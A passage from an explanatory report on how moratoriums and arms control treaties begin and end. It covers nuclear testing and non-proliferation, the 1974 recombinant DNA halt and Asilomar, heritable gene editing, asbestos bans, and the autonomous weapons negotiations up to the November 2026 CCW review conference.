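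Campaigners and governments both contributed to this turn. Many campaigners had chosen a test ban as a first step towards disarmament, and governments reduced it to a partial ban. The treaty ended the three powers' tests in the atmosphere, though France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. To win the US Senate's support, President John F. Kennedy's administration promised an active programme of underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

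Protest faded quickly. The historian Paul Boyer has argued that the treaty helped turn American activism into apathy by removing the most visible sign of the danger, though he also cites other causes, including the Vietnam War.

### The non-proliferation bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and other forecasts at the time put the number at 25 or 30. Ireland had been pressing the United Nations for an agreement to stop the spread since 1958. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states other than the five recognised nuclear powers agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their nuclear plants. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

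Governments made this bargain, not protesters. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think it became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. The Baruch Plan would have put the Soviet Union at a permanent disadvantage, while the 1968 treaty placed the disadvantage on countries that did not yet have the bomb.

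Nine states now have nuclear weapons, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the 1968 treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined. The treaty explains only part of the large gap between nine and the forecast 25. The forecasts largely counted countries that were able to build a bomb, and some, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection instead. The United States also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret programmes. The treaty made that pressure easier to apply because building a bomb was now a breach of an agreement rather than a national choice.

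Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of the world's governments gave up the right to nuclear weapons, while five were allowed to keep theirs. In exchange, the five promised to negotiate toward disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. Many of the other governments have complained ever since that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

### From the freeze to the missile treaties

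The two superpowers' arsenals kept growing through the 1970s. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, in which both countries would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners chose this demand because it was simple and did not require either side to disarm first. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for it in New York, and the freeze won most of the state referendums held on it that year. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, arguing that it would lock in a Soviet advantage, and the two countries never agreed to one.

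Hundreds of thousands of people in Western Europe protested against new American missiles, which NATO planned to deploy in response to the Soviet SS-20. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviet Union refused, and the first American missiles arrived in late 1983.

The Soviet and American leaders came closer to abolishing nuclear weapons than the protesters had. In January 1986 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000, and that October he and Reagan discussed doing so at a summit in Reykjavik. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defence programme to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Early in 1987 Gorbachev agreed to deal with the European missiles separately, and in December the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, under which their countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

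The treaty banned a whole class of missile, which made it simpler to verify than a cap, but the banned SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep. Inspectors therefore used a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The START agreement of 1991 then cut long-range weapons.

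Supporters of NATO's policy say deploying the missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Historians of the peace movement, notably Lawrence Wittner, give the protesters much of the credit for making governments negotiate. Both pressures existed in 1983, but the talks still broke down that year. The largest change between then and 1987 was Gorbachev's rise to power.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

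By the 2010s many governments had lost patience waiting for the disarmament negotiations promised in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Together with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, they followed the example of the landmine campaign and moved the negotiations to a body where no state had a veto. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use them.

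According to Democracy Now!, 101 countries have joined the nuclear ban treaty or are in the process of joining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, and neither are the NATO countries, Australia, Japan or South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection. Many more American allies joined the mine ban. Britain, France and Germany could give up mines and still take part in NATO's military plans, but NATO's strategy depends on nuclear weapons.

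The treaty's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

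The change of forum gave campaigners the text they wanted but has had no visible effect on the number of weapons. Giving up mines can make a country safer even if its neighbours keep theirs, but a nuclear-armed government believes that disarming alone would leave it open to attack or blackmail.

### Whether partial measures drained the pressure

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. Fujimoto and Benz argue, citing the nuclear treaties, that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks, and Scharre and Lamberth judge that the Cold War agreements restrained both sides. On this view, abolition was never a realistic option, but governments that had learned to count and inspect each other's missiles could then reduce them.

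The number of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between the test ban of 1963 and the peak of 1986, even though several arms control treaties were in force by then. The deep cuts came as the Cold War ended, and some did not depend on a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, for example, the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. START limited missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned to them, but it did not require either country to destroy the warheads it removed. Still, the treaties let both governments check each other's cuts in long-range forces, which neither would have found easy to make without verification.

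Protest shrank after the test ban of 1963, and again after the treaties of 1987 and 1991, while thousands of weapons remained. The opposite view is that these partial successes prevented abolition by sending people home, but there is little sign that continued protest could have brought abolition about. No nuclear power was close to disarming in 1963. At Reykjavik the obstacle was missile defence, and the freeze movement was already past its peak. Protest also revived strongly around 1980, when new missiles alarmed people, so the test ban had not ended it permanently. There is better support for the narrower criticism that governments, by giving up the demand to stop all tests in 1963, lost a chance to slow the design of new weapons when public pressure for a complete ban was strong.

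Recent events give less support to the hope that limits would gradually lead to disarmament. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August 2026 that, as the treaty neared its end, Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China. China was not part of the earlier treaties between the two countries, and its growing arsenal gives the United States a reason not to accept limits with Russia alone.

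Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

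## Moratoriums and safeguards in genetics and industry

The halt to nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, but biologists who stopped some genetic experiments in 1974 replaced their halt with graded safety rules within two years. Scientists have called for a halt to heritable human gene editing since 2015, but they have not agreed on how a halt should end. Many governments first set rules for the safe use of asbestos and later banned it.

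### The scientists' letter

Scientists who make recombinant DNA usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning work with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Part of the plan was to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

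By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. Biologists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

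The letter called for the halt to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". It proposed that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, appoint a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and that scientists hold an international meeting early the next year. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

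According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed the moratorium. It was easy to keep because it covered a short list of experiments that few laboratories could do, and a meeting to review it was months away.

### Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They disagreed sharply. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the halt without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer methods.

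Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, helped to narrow the disagreement by promoting the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in addition to sealing the laboratory itself. On the last morning the participants overwhelmingly backed his wording: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people, including Watson, voted against the full statement.

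Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk but kept the moratorium on the most dangerous ones, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly infectious organisms. The new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

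### Matching containment to risk

The guidelines combined two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the bacterium. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant* *DNA Research*, and Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describe the levels:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
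| P1 | Standard practice for a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air flows into the laboratory, not out of it |
| P4 | Isolated building or area; work done through gloves in airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 system; laboratory tests show that at most one in 100 million survives outside special conditions |
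| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals |

Suppose a researcher wanted to study a chicken gene by cutting up all the bird's DNA and putting the pieces into *E. coli*. The guidelines required P3 and EK2 because some of the pieces might carry a hidden virus. If the researcher first purified the gene to 99 percent and had evidence that it was harmless, one of the two requirements could drop by a level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. A researcher who started with the mixture could lower both by a level, to P2 with EK1, after isolating one piece and showing that it contained no harmful genes.

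The same experiment with monkey DNA required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. In January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few P4 laboratories could do the work, and for most biologists the halt in effect continued. The guidelines also prohibited six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. Some AI companies later modelled their safety levels on biological containment.

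### How the rules loosened

NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, thought the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he attributes this to a lack of advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the *E. coli* strain K-12 was to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines had no procedure for changing them, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

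The main evidence for relaxing the rules came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. NIH scientists also tested the risk directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. Opponents sued to block the study, but a court refused in March 1978. In the main experiments, mice that swallowed or were injected with the living bacteria did not become infected.

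The December 1978 revision lowered many containment levels, exempted the least worrying experiments and created a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, the public could comment, and the committee debated it in an open meeting before an official decided. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes what followed. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 percent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research. The committee considered making the remaining rules voluntary but voted 17 to 3 in 1982 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH funding.

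Talbot reported that by 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. This record alone could mean either that containment had worked or that it had never been needed. The mouse experiments and the safe record after 1981 make it more likely that containment was never needed for K-12, though not for every organism the guidelines covered.

### Who set the terms

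Berg chose the participants for the Asilomar conference, and nearly all of them had an interest in the research. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that decisions "must not be made without public participation", but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

The agenda at Asilomar was also narrow. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat they posed, was absent. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, finds that after Asilomar attention moved from the ethics of altering human beings to laboratory safety. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI and genomics, argues that competitive pressure led scientists to abandon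 most of the restrictions within a decade.

Fredrickson defends the scientists by arguing that they faced real uncertainty and stopped before anyone was hurt. They also gave up some of their own work. But good motives do not show that they chose the right rules. Better evidence comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the risks. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions.

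People with no stake in the work had thus reached almost the same answer on safety as the scientists. NIH also widened its own committee in 1978, reserving at least six of the 25 seats for experts in fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. Companies that wanted to grow bacteria in large volumes to make insulin did create competitive pressure, but the evidence on K-12 gave NIH an independent reason to relax the rules. The complaint about the agenda is stronger, because neither Asilomar nor the Cambridge board settled whether anyone should use the technique to alter human beings.

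The federal guidelines never bound private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a full vote. Some cities and states passed their own laws. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston biotechnology industry, finds that firms welcomed local rules because the rules made business more predictable.

### Gene editing and the missing decision-maker

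Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became feasible after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, urged scientists not to make gene-edited babies while the risks and ethics were under discussion. Another group wanted scientists to stop editing human reproductive cells even in the laboratory.

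That December an international summit in Washington took a position between the two. Laboratory research could continue, but it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use. The summit did not specify who would decide whether that consensus existed.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

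In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, called for a global moratorium under which governments would forbid all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, and publicly established that the use was justified and had broad support at home. Opponents replied that a formal moratorium would be hard to adjust as the science improved and would not stop someone willing to ignore existing rules.

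In 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised regulators not to allow clinical use of heritable human gene editing for the time being. Its expert committee published an oversight framework in 2021 that did not include a moratorium. The committee recommended an international registry of research, a way to report suspected illegal or unsafe work, and stronger national and institutional review. The framework can help governments that want to supervise gene editing, but WHO cannot compel any government to adopt it.

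In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a worldwide halt to heritable gene editing for ten years. One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited too little evidence of safety, few medical needs that other treatments could not meet, and no global agreement on the ethics. Governments had never jointly adopted a moratorium, although Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* describes the call as an extension of the earlier one. The new call has no legal force either, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out, and is meant to guide national legislatures.

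Commercial interest has grown since. In late 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. That November the three organisations repeated their position, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cited commercial efforts to normalise the practice. In June 2026 ISCT highlighted a news report that base editing, a method that changes single letters of DNA, had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated the case for waiting at least ten years.

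National law is stricter than these repeated calls might suggest. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. People mostly disagree about what should happen next.

Part of the difficulty is that some effects of editing an embryo might appear only decades later or in the next generation, whereas NIH could test K-12 on mice within months. No experiment can settle whether parents should be allowed to make such changes. *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), a statement from the organisers of an international summit on genome editing, argues that deliberation should stop putting science and technology first and consider a wider range of questions. Doing so would address the old complaint about Asilomar, but it would also make the conditions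 for ending a halt harder to define.

### Asbestos and the failure of controlled use

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and strengthens cement. Manufacturers put it in insulation, roofing, pipes and brakes. People who breathe in the fibres can develop scarred lungs, lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually appears decades after exposure.

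Britain limited dust in asbestos factories in 1931, and other countries later set their own exposure limits. In 1986 the members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted a convention that took largely the same approach, requiring exposure limits, monitoring and protective equipment. It also banned most spraying of asbestos and most uses of blue asbestos, which the members considered especially dangerous. Governments had to replace or prohibit other types where this was necessary for health and technically practicable. Producers of white asbestos, the main commercial type, cited the convention as support for "controlled use".

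Studies of who was falling ill undermined that policy. In 1995 the epidemiologist Julian Peto and colleagues projected that mesothelioma would kill about 3,000 British men a year by around 2020. Many of the victims were carpenters, plumbers and electricians who had cut or drilled into asbestos products without a factory's ventilation or monitoring. Because the disease appears long after exposure, these deaths reflected earlier and often weaker controls, and did not prove that the 1986 standards would fail in a well-run plant. But they showed that a manufacturer could not control a product for the whole life of a building. Rules on landmines had a similar weakness.

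France banned asbestos from January 1997. Canada, then a major exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that controlled use would protect people well enough. In 2001 the WTO's appeal judges upheld the ban. They accepted that France was entitled to try to stop the spread of the risk altogether, and that controlled use would not achieve this, particularly in building work and home repairs.

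Substitutes made it affordable to ban asbestos. By the 1990s manufacturers could use cellulose or synthetic fibres in cement and mineral wool in insulation, although regulators had to check that these were safer. The European Union required its members to ban nearly all remaining uses of asbestos by 2005. In 2006 the ILO's annual conference resolved that ending its use was the best way to protect workers, and that nobody should cite the ILO's 1986 asbestos convention to justify continued use. About 70 countries now have bans, but Russia, China and India are among those that still use asbestos. A UN list names chemicals that exporters may ship only with the importing country's informed consent. Adding a chemical requires consensus, and Russia and a few other countries have repeatedly blocked the addition of white asbestos.

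In the United States, lawsuits achieved much of what a ban on asbestos would have. A federal appeals court ruled in 1973 that manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn workers of its dangers. The largest producer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while facing more than 16,000 lawsuits. By 1989, American asbestos consumption had fallen to less than a tenth of its 1973 peak.

That year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to phase out almost all remaining products. An appeals court overturned most of it in 1991 because the law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure, and the agency had not properly examined options short of a ban. The judges also objected to the cost, which for some products came to tens of millions of dollars per life saved. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

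In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining known uses of white asbestos, including in the filters that eight chemical plants used to make chlorine. It stopped imports for those plants at once but gave some of them up to 12 years to convert. Industry groups challenged the rule in court. In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider parts of the ban, but it dropped that plan the following month. By 2024 few companies still depended on the material, and the law was much more favourable to a ban than in 1989, when the agency had tried to remove many products at once.

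### What brings a moratorium to an end

A moratorium may lapse before anyone has dealt with the danger, or continue because nobody has the job of reviewing it. Avoiding both outcomes requires a question that someone can answer, a body with the authority to answer it, and a rule for what happens after the answer.

| Halt or proposal | Question | Who decides | Rule for restarting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
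| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Can laboratories do these experiments safely? | International meeting, then NIH | Containment matched to risk | Most work resumed under rules |
| Cambridge, 1976 | Is the research safe for residents? | City council, advised by residents | Council vote after the board's report | Work allowed in February 1977 |
| US restriction on embryo editing, 2015 | None stated | Congress | None | Renewed year after year |
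| Gene editing proposal, 2019 | Is a particular use safe, justified and widely supported? | Each government | Fixed period, notice, then public review | No global agreement |
| Gene therapy groups' call, 2025 | Is editing safe, needed and ethically acceptable? | National legislatures | At least ten years' wait | No legal force |

The American restriction shows how a moratorium can block the review needed to decide whether to lift it. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration, which approves clinical trials, from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The agency therefore cannot formally assess whether any proposal has become safe enough. A moratorium also has to allow research on the danger itself, such as NIH's mouse study.

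Setting an end date for a moratorium forces people to revisit the issue, but it does not ensure that they will know more by then. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended well partly because biologists used the time to design containment and NIH paid for tests of the risk. The body in charge must also be free to conclude that work should not resume. NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence improved, but evidence about asbestos led many governments to replace controlled use with bans.

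## Autonomous weapons and the problem of defining them

The campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2013 by demanding a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Far more governments support this demand than supported the original one. But Russia and the United States still oppose binding rules, and in November 2026 the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate them.

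### From a ban to two tiers

Academics were among the first to object to these weapons, and in 2009 some of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Governments paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012. In April 2013 it and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a preventive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Several of its organisers had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The CCW's members began discussing the subject in 2014. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

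In 2019 the campaign set out the main elements of a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Each party would have a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit weapons that nobody could use under such control, for example because they were too complex for their operators to predict. It would also prohibit weapons that use sensor readings such as heat or weight to target people. Other weapons that choose their own targets would stay legal under rules that kept a person in control. A navy could keep an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, for instance, but might have to limit where and for how long it operated.

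The ICRC recommended a similar division in 2021, and diplomats came to call it the two-tier approach. Campaign lawyers, including Docherty, gave practical reasons for it. A duty to keep human control applies to what armies do, so negotiators would not have to guess what machines might exist in 20 years. A ban alone would also miss weapons that are acceptable in one setting and dangerous in another, such as a system that is safe in the open sea but not near a port. The lawyers kept some outright prohibitions because a clear ban stigmatizes a weapon. The campaign's petition still asks for a ban.

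Two-tier proposals can differ greatly in what they prohibit. In 2023 the United States, Britain and several allies submitted draft articles that also divided weapons into prohibited and regulated ones. But the articles mostly prohibited weapons that existing law already forbids, such as those that are indiscriminate by nature. A government could accept those prohibitions without giving up anything, whereas the campaign's version would outlaw any system designed to target people.

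### Why the category is hard to define

Negotiators could describe landmines and cluster munitions by their parts, weight and effects, but autonomy is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists who studied the campaign in 2020, pointed out that the same weapon may have more autonomy in one task than in another. A crew might steer a drone to the front by hand, let it search for tanks on its own, and then either approve the shot or let the drone fire without approval.

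Some weapons already choose their own targets. Guns that defend ships against missiles have done so for decades, because a person would react too slowly. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Defining autonomous weapons to include these could extend a ban to equipment that armed forces already rely on, but a definition that excludes them may cover very little.

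In 2018 China proposed a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons, covering only lethal weapons that act without human control for a whole mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways their makers did not expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. China signalled support that year for a ban on using autonomous weapons, which would have restricted it little under this definition.

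Most participants in the CCW talks came to prefer a broader definition from a 2012 US Defense Department directive, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally agreed on a similar definition in its *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without such intervention. The group still had the scope of the definition in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and its members had accepted the rest only on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

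Even with an agreed definition, outsiders would find it hard to tell which weapons met it. Two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, and an update could quickly make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous. Autonomy has no physical sign comparable to the neutrons that helped inspectors tell one Soviet missile from another.

Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury, since they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. ICRC surgeons could count landmine victims, but no surgeon can tell from a wound whether a person or a program chose the target. Campaigners therefore have trouble producing casualty figures like those that changed the debate on mines.

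The demand for human control avoids some of these difficulties because it does not require a list of forbidden machines, but people then have to agree on what control means. An officer who gets five seconds to approve each target a computer suggests has only nominal control. Another officer might send a drone against a column of tanks in an empty desert and approve none of its shots, yet have a much better idea of what it will hit. Article 36, a British organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to capture this difference, and Rosert and Sauer called the idea crucial but still fuzzy.

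Delegates were still arguing over what such a rule should contain in early 2026. At consultations summarised in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that do not allow meaningful human control. Others complained that the latest draft omitted earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability.

### Advice from the laser and landmine campaigns

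Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines. They found that all three had been good at raising awareness, supplying expertise and building coalitions. But they thought the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied its arguments and choice of forum from the earlier two, although the weapons were very different.

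| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Main evidence | Medical findings on eye injuries | Hospital data and photographs of victims | No casualty data or pictures of victims |
| Legal objection | Unnecessary suffering | Failure to spare civilians | Disputed; human control was not yet a binding legal principle |
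| Governments in the lead | Sweden and France | Canada | No clear leader |
| Forum and result | CCW ban, 1995 | Ban outside the CCW, 1997 | CCW talks; 30 states wanted a ban |

The name "killer robots" won press attention, usually with a picture of the Terminator, but it also made the weapons sound like science fiction. This let opponents say that the talks were about machines that did not exist. Blinding lasers had seemed less urgent for a similar reason when governments first discussed them in the 1970s.

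Rosert and Sauer made three recommendations. They first advised campaigners to rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because engineers may solve that problem and autonomous weapons might eventually follow the law at least as well as remotely operated ones. They advised campaigners to argue instead that a machine that decides to kill someone, however good its sensors, violates human dignity by treating that person as an object.

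The argument from dignity also has problems. Artillery fired at a map reference also kills soldiers whom no one has considered as individuals, yet armies do not regard artillery as an affront to dignity. Someone living near a battlefield might reasonably prefer a more accurate machine to a less accurate person. The argument applies only to weapons that attack people, so it supports the campaign's upper tier but gives no reason to restrict a system that shoots down missiles.

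Second, Rosert and Sauer recommended asking for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a class of weapon. They welcomed the campaign's 2019 proposal as a step in this direction. Third, they recommended contesting the consensus rule inside the CCW. They noted that consensus is a tradition in Geneva and that the convention does not necessarily require it, so members could in theory decide by majority vote. They advised against changing forums at that point because only 30 states supported a ban and no government had taken the lead as Canada had on mines.

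### The approach to the review conference

By 2026 the campaign's position was much stronger. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the CCW's expert group that the group's draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them and urged governments to launch negotiations in November.

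The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026). The consensus followed a good deal of bargaining. American and Russian negotiators had removed provisions on ethics and oversight from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relayed a Washington Post investigation.

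Supporters of a treaty then proposed ways to turn the report into law. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes a plan by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The seven states did not specify any prohibitions, leaving the protocol's content to the talks. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate.

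Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable the next day. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

### Five days in Geneva

The first obstacle was a procedural dispute unrelated to weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explains that the European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and had used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia accused the EU of abusing its status to "politicise the discussion" and wanted all observers to speak in one slot at the end of the day, with an assurance that the whole slot would stop if any state complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also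 objected. Two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November ended without adopting their agendas.

The dispute carried over to the review conference, which opened on Monday 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda, disrupting the first day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). When delegates turned to the weapons themselves, most wanted a treaty. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states supported one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). About a dozen states also backed the faster, one-year timetable.

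The text nevertheless grew weaker from Thursday to Saturday, as the drafts that Løvold followed show:

| Time | Proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in square brackets | Alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" appear; the aim is mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | New rules only "where appropriate" |
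| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | No promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing on whether it would be binding |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" both removed |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, and the majority dropped the idea overnight as one of several concessions to Russia and the United States. An intermediate draft had included "the presumption of a protocol", but that phrase was also removed.

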